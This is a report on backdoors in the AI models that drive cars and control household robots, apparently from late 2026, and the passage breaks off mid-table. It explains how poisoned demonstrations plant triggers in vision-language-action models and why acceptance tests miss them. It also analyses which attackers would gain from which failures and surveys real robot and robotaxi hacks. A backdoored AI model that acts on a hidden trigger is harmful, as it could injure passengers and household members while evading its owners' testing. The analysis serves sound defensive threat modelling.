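# Attackers' motives and harm scenarios for compromised self-driving cars and household robots

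## What a compromised driving or household AI is

Embodied AI is an AI system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them through a body, such as a driverless taxi or a humanoid robot that vacuums a flat. Both rely on models that developers train on many examples instead of writing a rule for every situation. Anyone who can alter the examples or the finished model may therefore be able to add a behaviour that the owner doesn't know about, which security researchers call a backdoor. A machine with a backdoor drives or cleans normally until a particular word, object, scene or movement appears, and then does something harmful.

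### From sensing to movement

Suppose someone asks a household robot to make coffee. Its microphone picks up the words and its cameras record the kitchen. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots controlled by a large language model (LLM), divides what happens next into four stages. First, the LLM breaks the request into actions: find a mug, put it under the spout, press the button, carry the mug to the table. Second, a translation module turns each action into commands the hardware can run, such as calls to the robot's programming interface or basic motor commands. Third, the motors and grippers carry out the commands. Fourth, the cameras record the result and send it back to the LLM, so the robot can try another cupboard if the first one held no mug.

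A car runs through much the same loop when there is an obstacle ahead. Its sensors register a shape in the lane. The software estimates what the shape is, how far away it is and whether it is moving, then decides whether to brake, steer round it or carry on, and sends commands to the brakes and steering. The next camera frame shows whether the gap is still closing. The car has less time for this than a household robot does. A robot can stand in front of an empty cupboard for ten seconds without causing harm, while a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second.

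This report distinguishes two designs because a backdoor shows up differently in each. The first is the task planner, a model (often a language model) that turns a request such as "make coffee" into a list of named actions for other software to perform. The list is text, so a person or a rule-checking program can read it before anything moves. A backdoor in a task planner would change the list, for instance by adding a step or swapping one object for another.

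The second design has no such list. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the machine's movements directly. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe the three components that modern VLAs share. A visual encoder converts the images into numerical features, a language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder produces commands such as the speed of the gripper or the torque at a joint. In symbols, the VLA is a policy

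$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l),$$

which gives the probability of each possible action $a_t$ at time $t$, given everything the robot has observed so far ($o_{\le t}$) and the instruction $l$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's internal parameters. Some VLAs output a whole run of future actions from a single observation, which makes for smoother motion but means that the robot replans less often. An end-to-end driving model does the same job for a car, with sensor data going in and a path or steering commands coming out. Nowhere in this stream of numbers is there a line that reads "pour" or "overtake", so a safeguard has to judge the motion itself. (A machine can also combine the designs, with a planner that hands "pick up the mug" to a VLA.)

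How developers train a VLA explains why backdoors are possible at all. Most VLAs learn by imitation, from recordings in which a person or a program performs the task correctly. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)\Big],$$

or in words, to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. Nothing in this formula separates a good demonstration from a malicious one. The recordings also come from many hands. Open X-Embodiment, one of the main collections, holds about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions and 22 types of robot, and Li and colleagues warn that developers often fine-tune VLAs on material that nobody may have vetted.

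### How a backdoor differs from other attacks

A backdoor is behaviour that someone hides in a model during training and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, object, scene or movement. Four other attacks can cause the same physical damage, and people often confuse them with backdoors.

- In a jailbreak, a user finds words that get a model past its safety training, so that it does something it should have refused.
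- An instruction planted in the surroundings is text or speech, on a sign for example, that the model takes for a command from its user.
- An adversarial image is a pattern that an attacker has worked out in advance to make an ordinary, unaltered model misread what the camera records.
- A remote takeover is control of a machine through a flaw in its software, radio link or cloud service, without any change to its model.

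In all four cases the model is still the one its developer meant to ship. Li and colleagues sort attacks by when they occur, with backdoors at training time and jailbreaks and adversarial patches at the time of use. Taking down the sign or repairing the radio link ends the attack that depended on it, whereas a backdoor is present in every car or robot that runs a copy of the model.

A backdoor and an adversarial image can look identical to a bystander, since both may involve an odd object in front of a camera. Investigators can tell them apart by testing how a model of the same design, trained without tampering, reacts to the object. If that model also misbehaves, the object is exploiting a general weakness and there may be no backdoor.

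### Attack success, clean performance and false activation

Researchers measure a backdoor in three ways. Attack success rate is the share of trials with the trigger in which the machine does what the attacker chose. Clean performance is how well the compromised model does its ordinary task without the trigger. False activation rate is the share of trials without the true trigger in which the hidden behaviour appears.

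In an invented example, a coffee robot has a backdoor that makes it tip the mug over when a trigger is in the room. A tester who knows the trigger runs 100 trials, half of them with the trigger present.

| | Tips the mug over | Serves the coffee | Fails some other way | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger present | 45 | 3 | 2 | 50 |
| No trigger | 1 | 47 | 2 | 50 |

The attack success rate is 90% (45 out of 50), clean performance is 94% (47 out of 50), and the false activation rate is 2% (1 out of 50).

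A buyer who has never heard of the trigger and wants to know whether the robot is fit for use can only run the tests in the second row. If the contract asks for 90% of coffees served, the robot passes. Comparing it with a clean model would not help much either. If the clean model served 48 cups out of 50, the difference would be one cup, or two percentage points, and chance alone moves a score like this by about three. The one mug the robot tipped over looks like clumsiness. Running more tests improves the chance of finding the trigger, but slowly. If the trigger turns up by accident in one ordinary run out of 10,000, a buyer who runs 1,000 tests still has roughly a 90% chance of never meeting it.

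Experiments support this, at least in simulation. *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on VLAs, tested three ways of planting a backdoor. All three had high attack success rates, and the models still performed at their standard level on clean inputs. Passing an acceptance test that measures only how well the machine does its job is therefore weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

The attack success rate also needs careful reading, because papers use the term for different things. A targeted behaviour is a specific harmful action, or manner of failing, that the attacker has chosen in advance. In an untargeted failure, the task is not completed and the attacker does not choose what happens instead. Untargeted failure is much easier to cause. In the *AttackVLA* experiments, one untargeted method came close to 100%. A targeted method, counted as successful only if the robot reproduced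 the attacker's sequence exactly, reached 81.5% and 75.2% on two sets of simulated tabletop tasks.

Untargeted figures also include failures that would have happened without the attack, as *AttackVLA* points out, and how many depends on the model. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), a clean version of OpenVLA, a widely studied open-source VLA, had no backdoor but still failed 32.3% of its tasks on average with the trigger in view, and 56% on the hardest of four task sets. A clean version of a related model, OpenVLA-OFT, failed only 5.8%. An untargeted "success rate" of 40% would therefore be alarming for OpenVLA-OFT but close to meaningless for OpenVLA.

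*SilentDrift* (2026) deals with this by reporting the relative drop in performance:

$$\text{attack success} = \frac{\text{clean success} - \text{success with trigger}}{\text{clean success}}.$$

For the coffee robot this gives (94 − 6) / 94, or about 94%. The formula removes the ordinary failures but also counts the two trials in which the robot failed without tipping the mug, so the result is higher than the 90% the attacker would care about. Someone who reads "94% attack success" in an abstract should check which of these calculations produced it before using it in a threat model.

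A measure similar to the false activation rate appears in *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation*, a 2025 paper on models that answer questions about pictures.

That paper reports false activations in slightly over 2% of cases for some models with one family of triggers. Robots may behave quite differently, so the figure shows only that the rate can be measured and can be above zero. The rate is useful to defenders because a false activation is the only trace of a backdoor that can appear in a test without the trigger.

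### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, what they can reach and what harm could follow. The threat model for a machine with a learned model has six parts, and the entries here are for the same invented coffee robot.

| Part | What to write down | Coffee robot |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Who would do this, and with what resources | A disgruntled contractor |
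| Goal | The result that the attacker wants | An expensive recall for the maker |
| Access | What the attacker can reach and knows | Some of the training recordings |
| Trigger | What sets the behaviour off, and how often it occurs by chance | An object found in a few kitchens |
| Harm | Who gets hurt or loses something, and how badly | Scalds, broken crockery |
| Safeguard | What would prevent, stop or soften the harm | A lid on the mug, a limit on arm speed |

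The access row covers both what attackers can touch and what they know, which researchers grade as white-, grey- or black-box knowledge. The rows also depend on one another. A contractor who wants a recall needs the robot to fail in many homes, so a trigger found in only one kitchen would be useless to him even if its attack success rate were high. Together, the rows form a harm scenario, which is a chain from trigger to decision to movement to injury or loss that also identifies who gains from it. Most experiments supply a trigger and a success rate, but whoever writes the threat model has to argue for the attacker, the goal and often the harm.

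### Where learned models drive and clean in late 2026

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in parts of the United States. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs them commercially in 13 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses California's regulatory data to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week. Waymo has about 4,000 cars, and *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) cites a report that the company wants five times as many within 14 months.

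At 357,000 rides a week, a false activation rate of 2% per ride would make cars misbehave on about 7,000 of them, and somebody would notice. At a rate of one in 100,000, cars would misbehave on only three or four rides a week, and these incidents could pass for ordinary faults.

Tesla's driverless service is smaller and slower. Its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, began carrying passengers in Austin in early September, and Stanciuc (2026), in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*, reports that the US road-safety regulator is in contact with the company about it. Tesla claims more than 3.11 million driverless miles without an injury between January and mid-October. That total excludes miles with a safety monitor on board, and the service keeps to low-speed streets in limited areas, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including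 One At High Speed*. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months*, citing the trade site Electrek, reports that across 43 crash reports the median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest 29 mph, so the record is of little use for judging a failure at motorway speed.

People still supervise these cars, mostly from a distance. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote staff give advice, which the car's software can accept or reject, and that they do not drive. Tesla's remote operators sometimes drive. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* lists five collisions that followed such an intervention, the fastest at a stated 9 mph, and notes that Tesla does not disclose how often its operators step in. Neither arrangement would let a person react to a sudden swerve in time. Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Full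 Self-Driving (Supervised) instead require a human at the wheel to watch the road and take over when needed.

Some experiments on VLAs may not apply to these fleets. Li and colleagues write that companies and researchers are still developing VLA-based driving, and a result from a simulated robot arm applies to a robotaxi only to the extent that the two systems are similar.

Household robots are well behind self-driving cars in deployment. More than 60% of robot shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. The best-documented household service is a pilot by Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up that sends humanoid robots to clean flats. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which reports on a test by MIT Technology Review,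 the service had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings by early November, and a robot left taps dripping and knocked things over during the test.

Accounts of who controls Tau's robots differ somewhat. Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, writes that a person operates each robot from a central location with AI help. The company's co-founder says the robot can vacuum and mop without human help. Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*, drawing on Reuters, lists loading the dishwasher, making the bed and scrubbing the bath among the chores that need the remote operator. Probably both accounts are right, and the AI does a few simple chores while a person watches and does the rest.

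The other machine to watch is NEO, a humanoid from the American company 1X. In April, 1X (2026) announced that its factory had started full production, that it had sold more than 10,000 units in advance and that it planned to make the first customer deliveries this year. NEO's AI runs on the robot itself. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the robot will at first do only basic chores on its own. For anything harder, early owners can book a 1X employee to guide it using a virtual-reality headset, but 1X initially blocks cooking altogether.

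While a person is steering the robot, the model isn't choosing the movements, so a backdoor in it can do little, and remote takeover of the link between operator and robot is the more pressing worry. That will change if the operators leave. Tau's chief executive expects to phase them out around 2028 or 2029, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How Much Does Tau Robotics' Home Cleaning Robot Cost?*, and the company is using data from its cleanings to train the models that would replace them.

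## Who would want a car or household robot to fail

In the threat model for the coffee robot, the attacker was a disgruntled contractor who wanted a recall. Other people might attack the same robot for other reasons, and those reasons determine which failures are useful to them. Some need a person to get hurt or the machine to stop. Others want a way into the house, or want information and would prefer that nothing go wrong. Attackers also differ in whether they want the result to look deliberate. Someone hoping for an insurance payout needs the crash to look like an accident, whereas a terrorist group gains little from an attack that everyone blames on a software bug.

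| Attacker | What they gain | What they need | Should it look like an accident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who wants to hurt one person | Revenge, perhaps an inheritance | Injury to that person | Yes |
| Fraudster | Insurance or compensation money | A minor crash or breakage | Yes |
| Competitor | The maker's customers | Repeated failures, or one bad one | Yes, and the maker's fault |
| Insider | Revenge or a bribe | Stoppage or embarrassment | Yes |
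| Terrorist | Fear and publicity | Injury, preferably in many places | No |
| Extortionist | A ransom | Stoppage, or a believable threat of it | Not to the company |
| Protester or prankster | Attention or amusement | Stoppage or odd behaviour | No |
| Thief | Valuables | Access, and knowledge of when the home is empty | No visible failure wanted |
| Stalker | Power over the victim | Pictures, sound and location | No visible failure wanted |
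| State | Intelligence, and leverage in a crisis | Information now, perhaps stoppage later | It should at least be deniable |

The table is mostly reasoning about what each motive requires. Only a few of these attackers have turned up in real incidents so far.

### Attackers who need an apparent accident

Someone who wants to hurt one particular person has the narrowest requirements. The robot has to spill boiling water on that person, for example, and not on a visitor. An untargeted failure is almost useless, because a robot that freezes in the kitchen hurts nobody. A low attack success rate is also a serious problem, because a second odd accident with the same victim would make people suspicious. The attacker also has to get the trigger in front of the right machine at the right moment, so a spouse, relative or carer is a more likely attacker than a stranger. But a relative who owns the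 robot can often steer it directly, so a hidden trigger would be useful mainly as an alibi, because the robot's logs would show nobody at the controls.

An insurance fraudster would want to avoid causing a death, because police and experts would then take the machine apart. A slow collision that bends a bumper is much better for the fraudster, provided that the other driver's insurer pays. The section on cars discusses an experiment that assumes this motive. Household robots offer less opportunity for fraud, since a broken television might support a claim, but probably not one large enough to cover the cost of tampering with a model.

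A competitor gains if customers or regulators lose faith in the maker, which can happen after a single crash. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the service about 14 months later. Nobody had attacked the car, but the case gives an idea of how much a rival could gain from one crash. But the rival's managers would risk prison, and people who lose faith in one company's robotaxis may well lose faith in others.

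An insider such as the contractor already has some of the access that other attackers must obtain. He also doesn't need to cause a specific failure, because a robot that keeps dropping things is embarrassing whatever it drops. He does need the failures to look accidental. If the company suspects sabotage, he will be one of the few suspects, since few people could have altered the training data.

### Attackers who want the failure noticed

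A terrorist wants to injure people and wants the public to know who did it. Until the attack begins, though, a terrorist needs secrecy as much as a fraudster does. The attack also has to do its damage quickly, because the company will take its cars off the road once they start swerving. A trigger that sets off one car a week would therefore be a poor choice for a terrorist, even if every crash were fatal.

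An extortionist demands money to end a stoppage or not to start one. Waymo's California figures for September come to about 51,000 driverless rides a day, so the company could easily estimate how much money it would lose if its fleet were grounded. It would first have to believe the threat, though. A backdoor is harder to use for this than locking the company out of its own servers, because the extortionist has to trigger the backdoor to prove it exists, and each demonstration gives the company's engineers a recording of the trigger. They can then test for the behaviour or go back to an older model.

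Protesters want an audience and usually don't want anyone hurt, since an injury would turn the public against their cause. Blocking a street is enough for them, and a prankster may settle for less, such as making a vacuum cleaner swear. Neither has much reason to spend months on a hidden trigger when an app or a traffic cone gets the same result.

### Attackers who want nothing to fail

A burglar wants to know what is in a house and when it is empty, and a stalker wants to watch and listen. A visible fault is a setback for both, since the owner may unplug the robot. A backdoor is also a poor tool for spying because it changes what the machine does but, unlike remote takeover, doesn't by itself send pictures to anyone. A backdoor could still be useful to them if the robot had hands and could unlock a door when a trigger was present.

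Scammers can profit from the same information without going near the house. One user profile in the Energize Lab case, discussed below, described a 52-year-old customer service worker as kind, isolated and slow to trust her family. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) points out that such details could help attackers pick and manipulate targets.

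States plan furthest ahead. An intelligence service might collect maps and conversations for years and also want the ability to stop a rival country's machines in a crisis. Of all the attackers in the table, a state probably has the best use for a backdoor, because it can wait and may have influence over a manufacturer. It would want to be able to deny involvement afterwards, which is easier if the failure looks like a malfunction than if an intrusion leaves traces on a server.

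### Malice and mischief so far

The best-known malicious attack on household robots was rather petty. In May 2024 strangers took control of several Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in American homes. Cyber Daily's *Robot vacuum cleaners yell racial slurs, chase pets after cyber attack* (2024), drawing on reporting by the Australian broadcaster ABC, describes an intruder who used the live camera feed and the remote control. One owner restarted his vacuum and reset the password, but the trouble continued. Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* reports that another vacuum chased a dog around a Los Angeles home while hackers shouted abuse through the speaker, and that five days later one in El Paso repeated racial slurs until it was unplugged. ABC reported that it was unclear how many vacuums the hackers had reached.

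The motive can only be guessed at, though one owner had the impression that the intruder was "a kid, maybe a teenager". The incidents could have been much worse without anyone finding out. A father told ABC that he worried the camera had caught his children or himself undressed, and a voyeur with the same access would have had good reason to keep quiet.

The clearest case on the road involved cars with human drivers. On 1 September 2022, someone placed bulk orders with Yandex Taxi, Russia's largest taxi service, and sent the cars to one part of Moscow. Yandex confirmed the attack and counted several dozen affected drivers, according to Engadget's *Anonymous claims responsibility for Moscow traffic jam tied to app exploit* (2022). Security Affairs (2022) reports that a main street was completely blocked for more than two hours, but a Yandex spokesperson quoted by Carscoops (2022) said the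 company cleared the problem in about an hour. The hacker collective Anonymous claimed the attack and said it had worked with the IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer group. If that claim is true, the motive was political. Yandex changed its routing algorithm afterwards.

The attackers in Moscow caused a stoppage without touching a car. The same method should work against robotaxis, and apparently it has on a small scale. Riley Walz, a San Francisco programmer, claimed in 2025 that about 50 people had ordered Waymos to the same dead-end street as a prank. Others have interfered with the cars directly. In the summer of 2023, activists from Safe Street Rebel immobilised Waymo and Cruise cars in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, in protest against the spread of driverless taxis. In February 2024, a crowd in the city's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo and set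 it on fire, for reasons that remain unclear.

Owners have also caused trouble in public with their humanoid robots. In Macau in March 2026, a Unitree G1, which is about 1.3 metres tall, followed a 70-year-old woman through the streets. Its owner was steering it for a promotion, and the police returned it with a warning, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Allemagne : un robot saisi pour harcèlement sexuel présumé contre une adolescente* (2026).

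German police are investigating a more serious case. On the night of 10 October 2026, a small humanoid robot allegedly groped a 16-year-old girl outside a fast-food restaurant in Cologne. The police seized the robot and the phones of two suspects, aged 16 and 19, who had allegedly livestreamed the scene. Neither had been charged by 14 October. Geo News' *German police seize robot after it allegedly sexually assaults a 16-year-old girl* (2026) also reports that German law on sexual harassment generally requires physical contact between people, which complicates the case.

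The robot's owner says it bumped into the girl by accident. A clip he published shows it hitting a young woman from behind, but Spider's Web's *Robot zaatakował nastolatkę i zachowywał się nieobyczajnie. Wkroczyła policja* (2026) notes that the clip may not cover the whole incident and that the police have not confirmed his account. Investigators are trying to find out whether someone was steering the robot, it was making preprogrammed movements, or its automatic systems played a part, according to Digitalic's *Robot "arrestato" Colonia per molestie sessuali a una sedicenne* (2026). Nothing in these accounts suggests a hack. The police have already found the owner of the robot, which costs around $6,000, but they still have to determine who or what chose the movement, the same question a backdoor would raise.

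### What researchers have been able to do

Far more evidence comes from people who meant no harm. In February 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to drive his own DJI Romo, a robot vacuum, with a PlayStation controller. Fortune (2026) reports that he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, which then gave him access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries as if he owned them. He could see live video, switch on microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes, and Popular Science adds that the vacuums' internet addresses revealed roughly where they were. This is nearly everything a burglar would want, and Azdoufal found it by accident. DJI says that it had found the flaw itself in late January, and it issued fixes on 8 and 10 February.

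Azdoufal then deliberately investigated Eilik and Eiliko, pocket-sized talking companion robots from the Chinese company Energize Lab, and published his findings in October 2026. He counted between 61,500 and 68,000 robots active within the past year. Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats* reports 8.3 million readable conversations and almost 32,000 profiles related to children, while TechSpot reports 13 million conversations.

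Unusually, Azdoufal could also change the robots' behaviour. He could switch a robot to a different AI model, replace its voice and rewrite its personality, and he says that owners wouldn't notice. A reporter's robot began insisting that the Earth was flat and claimed that her parents had died in a car crash. Some safeguards still worked, and the robot warned against getting into a stranger's car when the reporter asked about it. But in a later test it gave sexually explicit, coercive orders. Azdoufal said that an attacker could do the same to every robot at once. The toy is too small to injure anyone by moving, so the danger is what a child might do after listening to it.

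Real attackers had also broken into an Energize Lab server in March 2026, through the website of a Pakistani college that shared the server, and installed malicious software. Azdoufal thought they were "one permission check away from replacing the firmware", but found no evidence that they had replaced it. Nothing is known about their motive, and they may not have realised that the server had anything to do with robots. Energize Lab has since apologised, closed outside access and switched off the interface that allowed strangers to change the robots' answers, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Tehlikeli oyuncak! Dünyada tepki topladı, Türkiye'de satışta*.

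The Unitree humanoids are more relevant to physical danger. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a wireless flaw that gave complete control of Unitree's G1 and H1 humanoids and its Go2 and B2 four-legged robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) calls it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid, as far as the magazine's editors know. The researchers say that an infected robot could infect others within radio range without anyone's help.

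A second disclosure followed in August 2026, when Olivier Laflamme showed that he could take full control of a G1 from nearby without a password. His attack could also spread between robots, but he tested this on only two robots in one room, so the evidence does not yet support talk of robot epidemics. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree fixed part of the vulnerability in July, before he published, and that an update on 1 September reportedly fixes the rest. Laflamme had not checked the update himself.

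Qiao (2025), in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, describes a researcher at the security firm Darknavy hijacking a Unitree humanoid. About a minute after he began, the robot stopped responding to its controller and, on his command, rushed at a reporter swinging its fist. The firm needed about an hour to take over a four-legged robot from another maker, Deep Robotics. At GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai, researchers hijacked robots by voice command and by short-range radio, and the compromised robots passed the attack on to others nearby. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* notes that the attack also reached robots that nobody was using at the time, and OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* gives a similar account. These staged demonstrations with willing participants show that a stranger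 can make a humanoid lunge at someone, but they don't show that any criminal has wanted to.

The problem extends well beyond Unitree and DJI. A researcher known as tokay0 found that someone could use one Shark vacuum to command another and, on some models, to access its camera. In one day he saw about 674,000 devices send replies linked to the command feature, though he took control only of a vacuum he had bought himself. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, fixed the flaw in July 2026, and there is no public evidence that criminals used it. Spain's cyber security agency has also warned that anyone connected to the internal Wi-Fi of a Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use, could steer it or trigger its emergency stop. The agency's notice lists no fix.

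Cars have a longer history of being hacked. In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek disabled a Jeep Cherokee on a motorway from several miles away while a *Wired* journalist was driving it, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. One engineer quoted by Qiao thinks robots are now more exposed than cars, because robots often ship with remote-login tools for developers, which car companies usually switch off.

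A public database of security flaws partly supports that worry. The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened it in December 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the database has 255 records specific to robots, and that an attacker could exploit 167 of the flaws over a network without logging in or needing the user to do anything. Only about half have a confirmed fix. By the group's own assessment, 81 could have serious physical effects, but a flaw can be counted among them without having hurt anyone.

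### The cases side by side

| Kind | Case | What happened | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, known or suspected | Ecovacs vacuums, US, 2024 | Strangers spied on, chased and insulted households | Unknown, perhaps amusement |
| | Waymo in San Francisco, 2024 | A crowd burned an empty car | Unclear |
| | Energize Lab server, 2026 | Intruders installed malicious software | Unknown |
| | Humanoid in Cologne, 2026 | Alleged groping, broadcast live | Unproven; the owner says it was an accident |
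| Protest, prank or publicity | Yandex taxis, Moscow, 2022 | Bulk orders caused a traffic jam | Political, by Anonymous's account |
| | Traffic cones, San Francisco, 2023 | Activists immobilised robotaxis | Opposition to driverless taxis |
| | Waymo orders, San Francisco, 2025 | About 50 people called cars to one street, by the organiser's account | Amusement |
| | Humanoid in Macau, 2026 | A robot followed a woman of 70 | Promotion |
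| Researchers' demonstration | Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | Remote shutdown on a motorway | To expose the flaw |
| | Unitree robots, 2025 and 2026 | Full takeover, a lunge at a reporter, spread between robots | To expose the flaws |
| | Shark vacuums, 2026 | One vacuum could command others | To expose the flaw |
| | Eilik and Eiliko robots, 2026 | Conversations read, personality rewritten | To expose the flaws |
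| Accidental discovery | DJI Romo, 2026 | One owner could reach nearly 7,000 vacuums | To steer his own vacuum |

None of these people used a backdoor in a learned model, and no confirmed attack of that kind on a car or household robot seems to be public. They got in through servers, radio links or apps, used a machine they owned, or walked up to a car in the street.

Two of the demonstrations come close to a backdoor attack. Anyone who could switch Eiliko to a model of their choice could presumably have switched it to one with a backdoor. heise online's *39C3* reports from a talk in December 2025 that Darknavy made a Unitree robot punch a test dummy when someone said a codeword. A backdoor would look the same to a bystander, but the researchers had changed the robot's firmware rather than hidden the punch in a model during training.

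The absence of backdoor cases is weaker evidence than it may appear. Pranksters and protesters want people to notice what they have done, so their attacks are bound to be over-represented among public incidents. A successful fraud or murder would be recorded as a malfunction, if at all, and would be hard to pick out among the many ordinary ones. In February 2025 a Unitree H1 lunged at a festival-goer in Tianjin who had offered it a handshake, which OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) attributes to a programming or sensor error. Qiao reports a robot that slammed into children at a Beijing trade fair and another that injured an employee's foot. There is no sign that anyone tampered with these machines, and ordinary faults are by far the more likely explanation. Still, a finding of "programming or sensor error" doesn't rule out a backdoor unless somebody examined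 the model.

### What police and governments fear

In December 2025 Europol, the European Union's police agency, published a report on robots and crime, which Riehle (2026) summarises in *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems*. Europol's executive director, Catherine De Bolle, said that "the integration of unmanned systems into crime is already here". The examples quoted in Futurism's *Crimes of the Future* are about drones, which people have reported more often around European infrastructure, and about pilots who sell their services online. Europol calls this "crime-at-a-distance". A criminal who hires a pilot doesn't need to hijack anyone's machine, so these examples are good evidence that criminals will use robots but little evidence on whether they will sabotage other people's. Robotics experts told The Verge they doubted that robots would spread as quickly as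 Europol's researchers imagine.

Governments worry more about other governments. In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce banned connected cars that contain certain Chinese or Russian technology. The ban applies to software from model year 2027 and to connectivity hardware from model year 2030. The department argued that a foreign state could use the cars to gather data or could control them remotely. According to Recorded Future, Poland bars vehicles with many sensors from entering military sites because it fears surveillance.

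On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026), the US communications regulator, added foreign-made mobile robots, such as humanoids and quadrupeds, to its list of equipment that threatens national security. It acted on findings dated the day before, from a group of agencies convened by the White House, according to a public notice from the FCC (2026). In a public statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots, to protect US AI build-out*, the regulator warned of supply-chain weaknesses that "could disrupt" the economy and of risks to critical infrastructure. These warnings describe what the robots could do. Security isn't the only motive for the ban, because the administration also wants manufacturers to move to the United States.

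The strongest evidence for the spying argument is a study, cited by Recorded Future, which found that the Unitree G1 sent sensor and status data to outside servers every 300 seconds without the operator's knowledge, potentially including sound and video. That data would be useful to an intelligence service, but also to a company that wants to know why its robots fall over, and it isn't clear from the data flow alone which purpose it serves. Recorded Future also calls a major "cyber-physical incident" involving embodied AI "almost certain" within ten years, such as a large-scale factory shutdown, a hijacked robot injuring someone, or a robot mapping a secret site for industrial spies. The company sells threat intelligence, and it bases the forecast on earlier flaws and the Ecovacs case rather than on a calculation.

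The American robot ban applies only to unreleased models, so Unitree robots already on sale can stay on sale unless the FCC revokes their authorisation. The ban is also aimed at only one kind of attacker, a foreign state with influence over a manufacturer. The intruders who shouted through Ecovacs vacuums did not need that influence, and Shark and Ghost Robotics, which makes the Vision 60, are both American brands.

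## Which tasks make failure useful to an attacker

An attacker gains nothing when a household robot drops a towel that somebody can simply pick up. Much of the research on VLA backdoors would still count this as a successful attack, because it counts any task that fails while the trigger is present. Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *BadVLA*, presented what they call the first backdoor attack on VLAs and scored it this way. They acknowledge that the paper "does not explore the potential severity or downstream misuse" of such backdoors. Newer work has the same gap, including *FlipVLA* (2026), which appeared in November and again makes "untargeted task failures" the attacker's goal.

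Many of these experiments use LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. *FreezeVLA* (2025), a paper on attacks that paralyse a robot, lists tasks such as putting the ketchup in the basket, the bowl on the plate and the wine bottle on the rack. The closest to dangerous is turning on a stove, and a robot that fails at this leaves the stove off. An attack success rate of 98% on LIBERO therefore shows that an attacker can make the robot fail, but not that anyone would gain from the failure.

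### Four tests for a task

Four questions help to judge a task separately from the attack success rate.

Tasks such as braking for a cyclist, turning off a hob and handing over medicine prevent harm. If the machine fails to do them, somebody may get hurt, so an attacker could cause an injury without controlling how the machine fails. Folding a shirt doesn't prevent harm, so stopping a robot from doing it wouldn't injure anyone in this way.

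A stoppage is more useful to an attacker when it costs someone money. A robotaxi earns nothing while it stands still. Waymo provides roughly 51,000 driverless rides a day in California, so at an assumed fare of $20, it would lose about $1 million in revenue for each day its fleet there was out of service. A household loses little if its robot stops working for an afternoon, but the maker could face a large bill for refunds if every robot stopped at once.

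A failure can be useful to an attacker if it makes a home easier to enter. A robot might leave a front door unlocked, a garage open or an alarm switched off, and a burglar can exploit this hours later.

Whether a failure passes for an ordinary fault depends on how often the machine fails in the same way without an attack. If a cleaning robot leaves taps dripping, as one did during a journalist's test, its owner wouldn't be very surprised if it left a hob on. But if a car that has safely passed thousands of pedestrians runs one over, there will be an investigation. Attacks are therefore harder to disguise on more reliable machines, but people will also trust those machines with more dangerous tasks.

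### Ten tasks compared

The table applies the four tests to ten tasks, starting with those whose failure is most useful to an attacker. Failure here means that the machine simply doesn't do the task. The ratings are judgements, since no experiment has compared these tasks.

| Rank | Task | Could someone get hurt if it isn't done? | Does a stoppage cost money? | Does failure open something? | Would it pass for an ordinary fault? |
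|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yielding to a pedestrian | Yes, within seconds | Yes, if regulators ground the fleet | No | At first |
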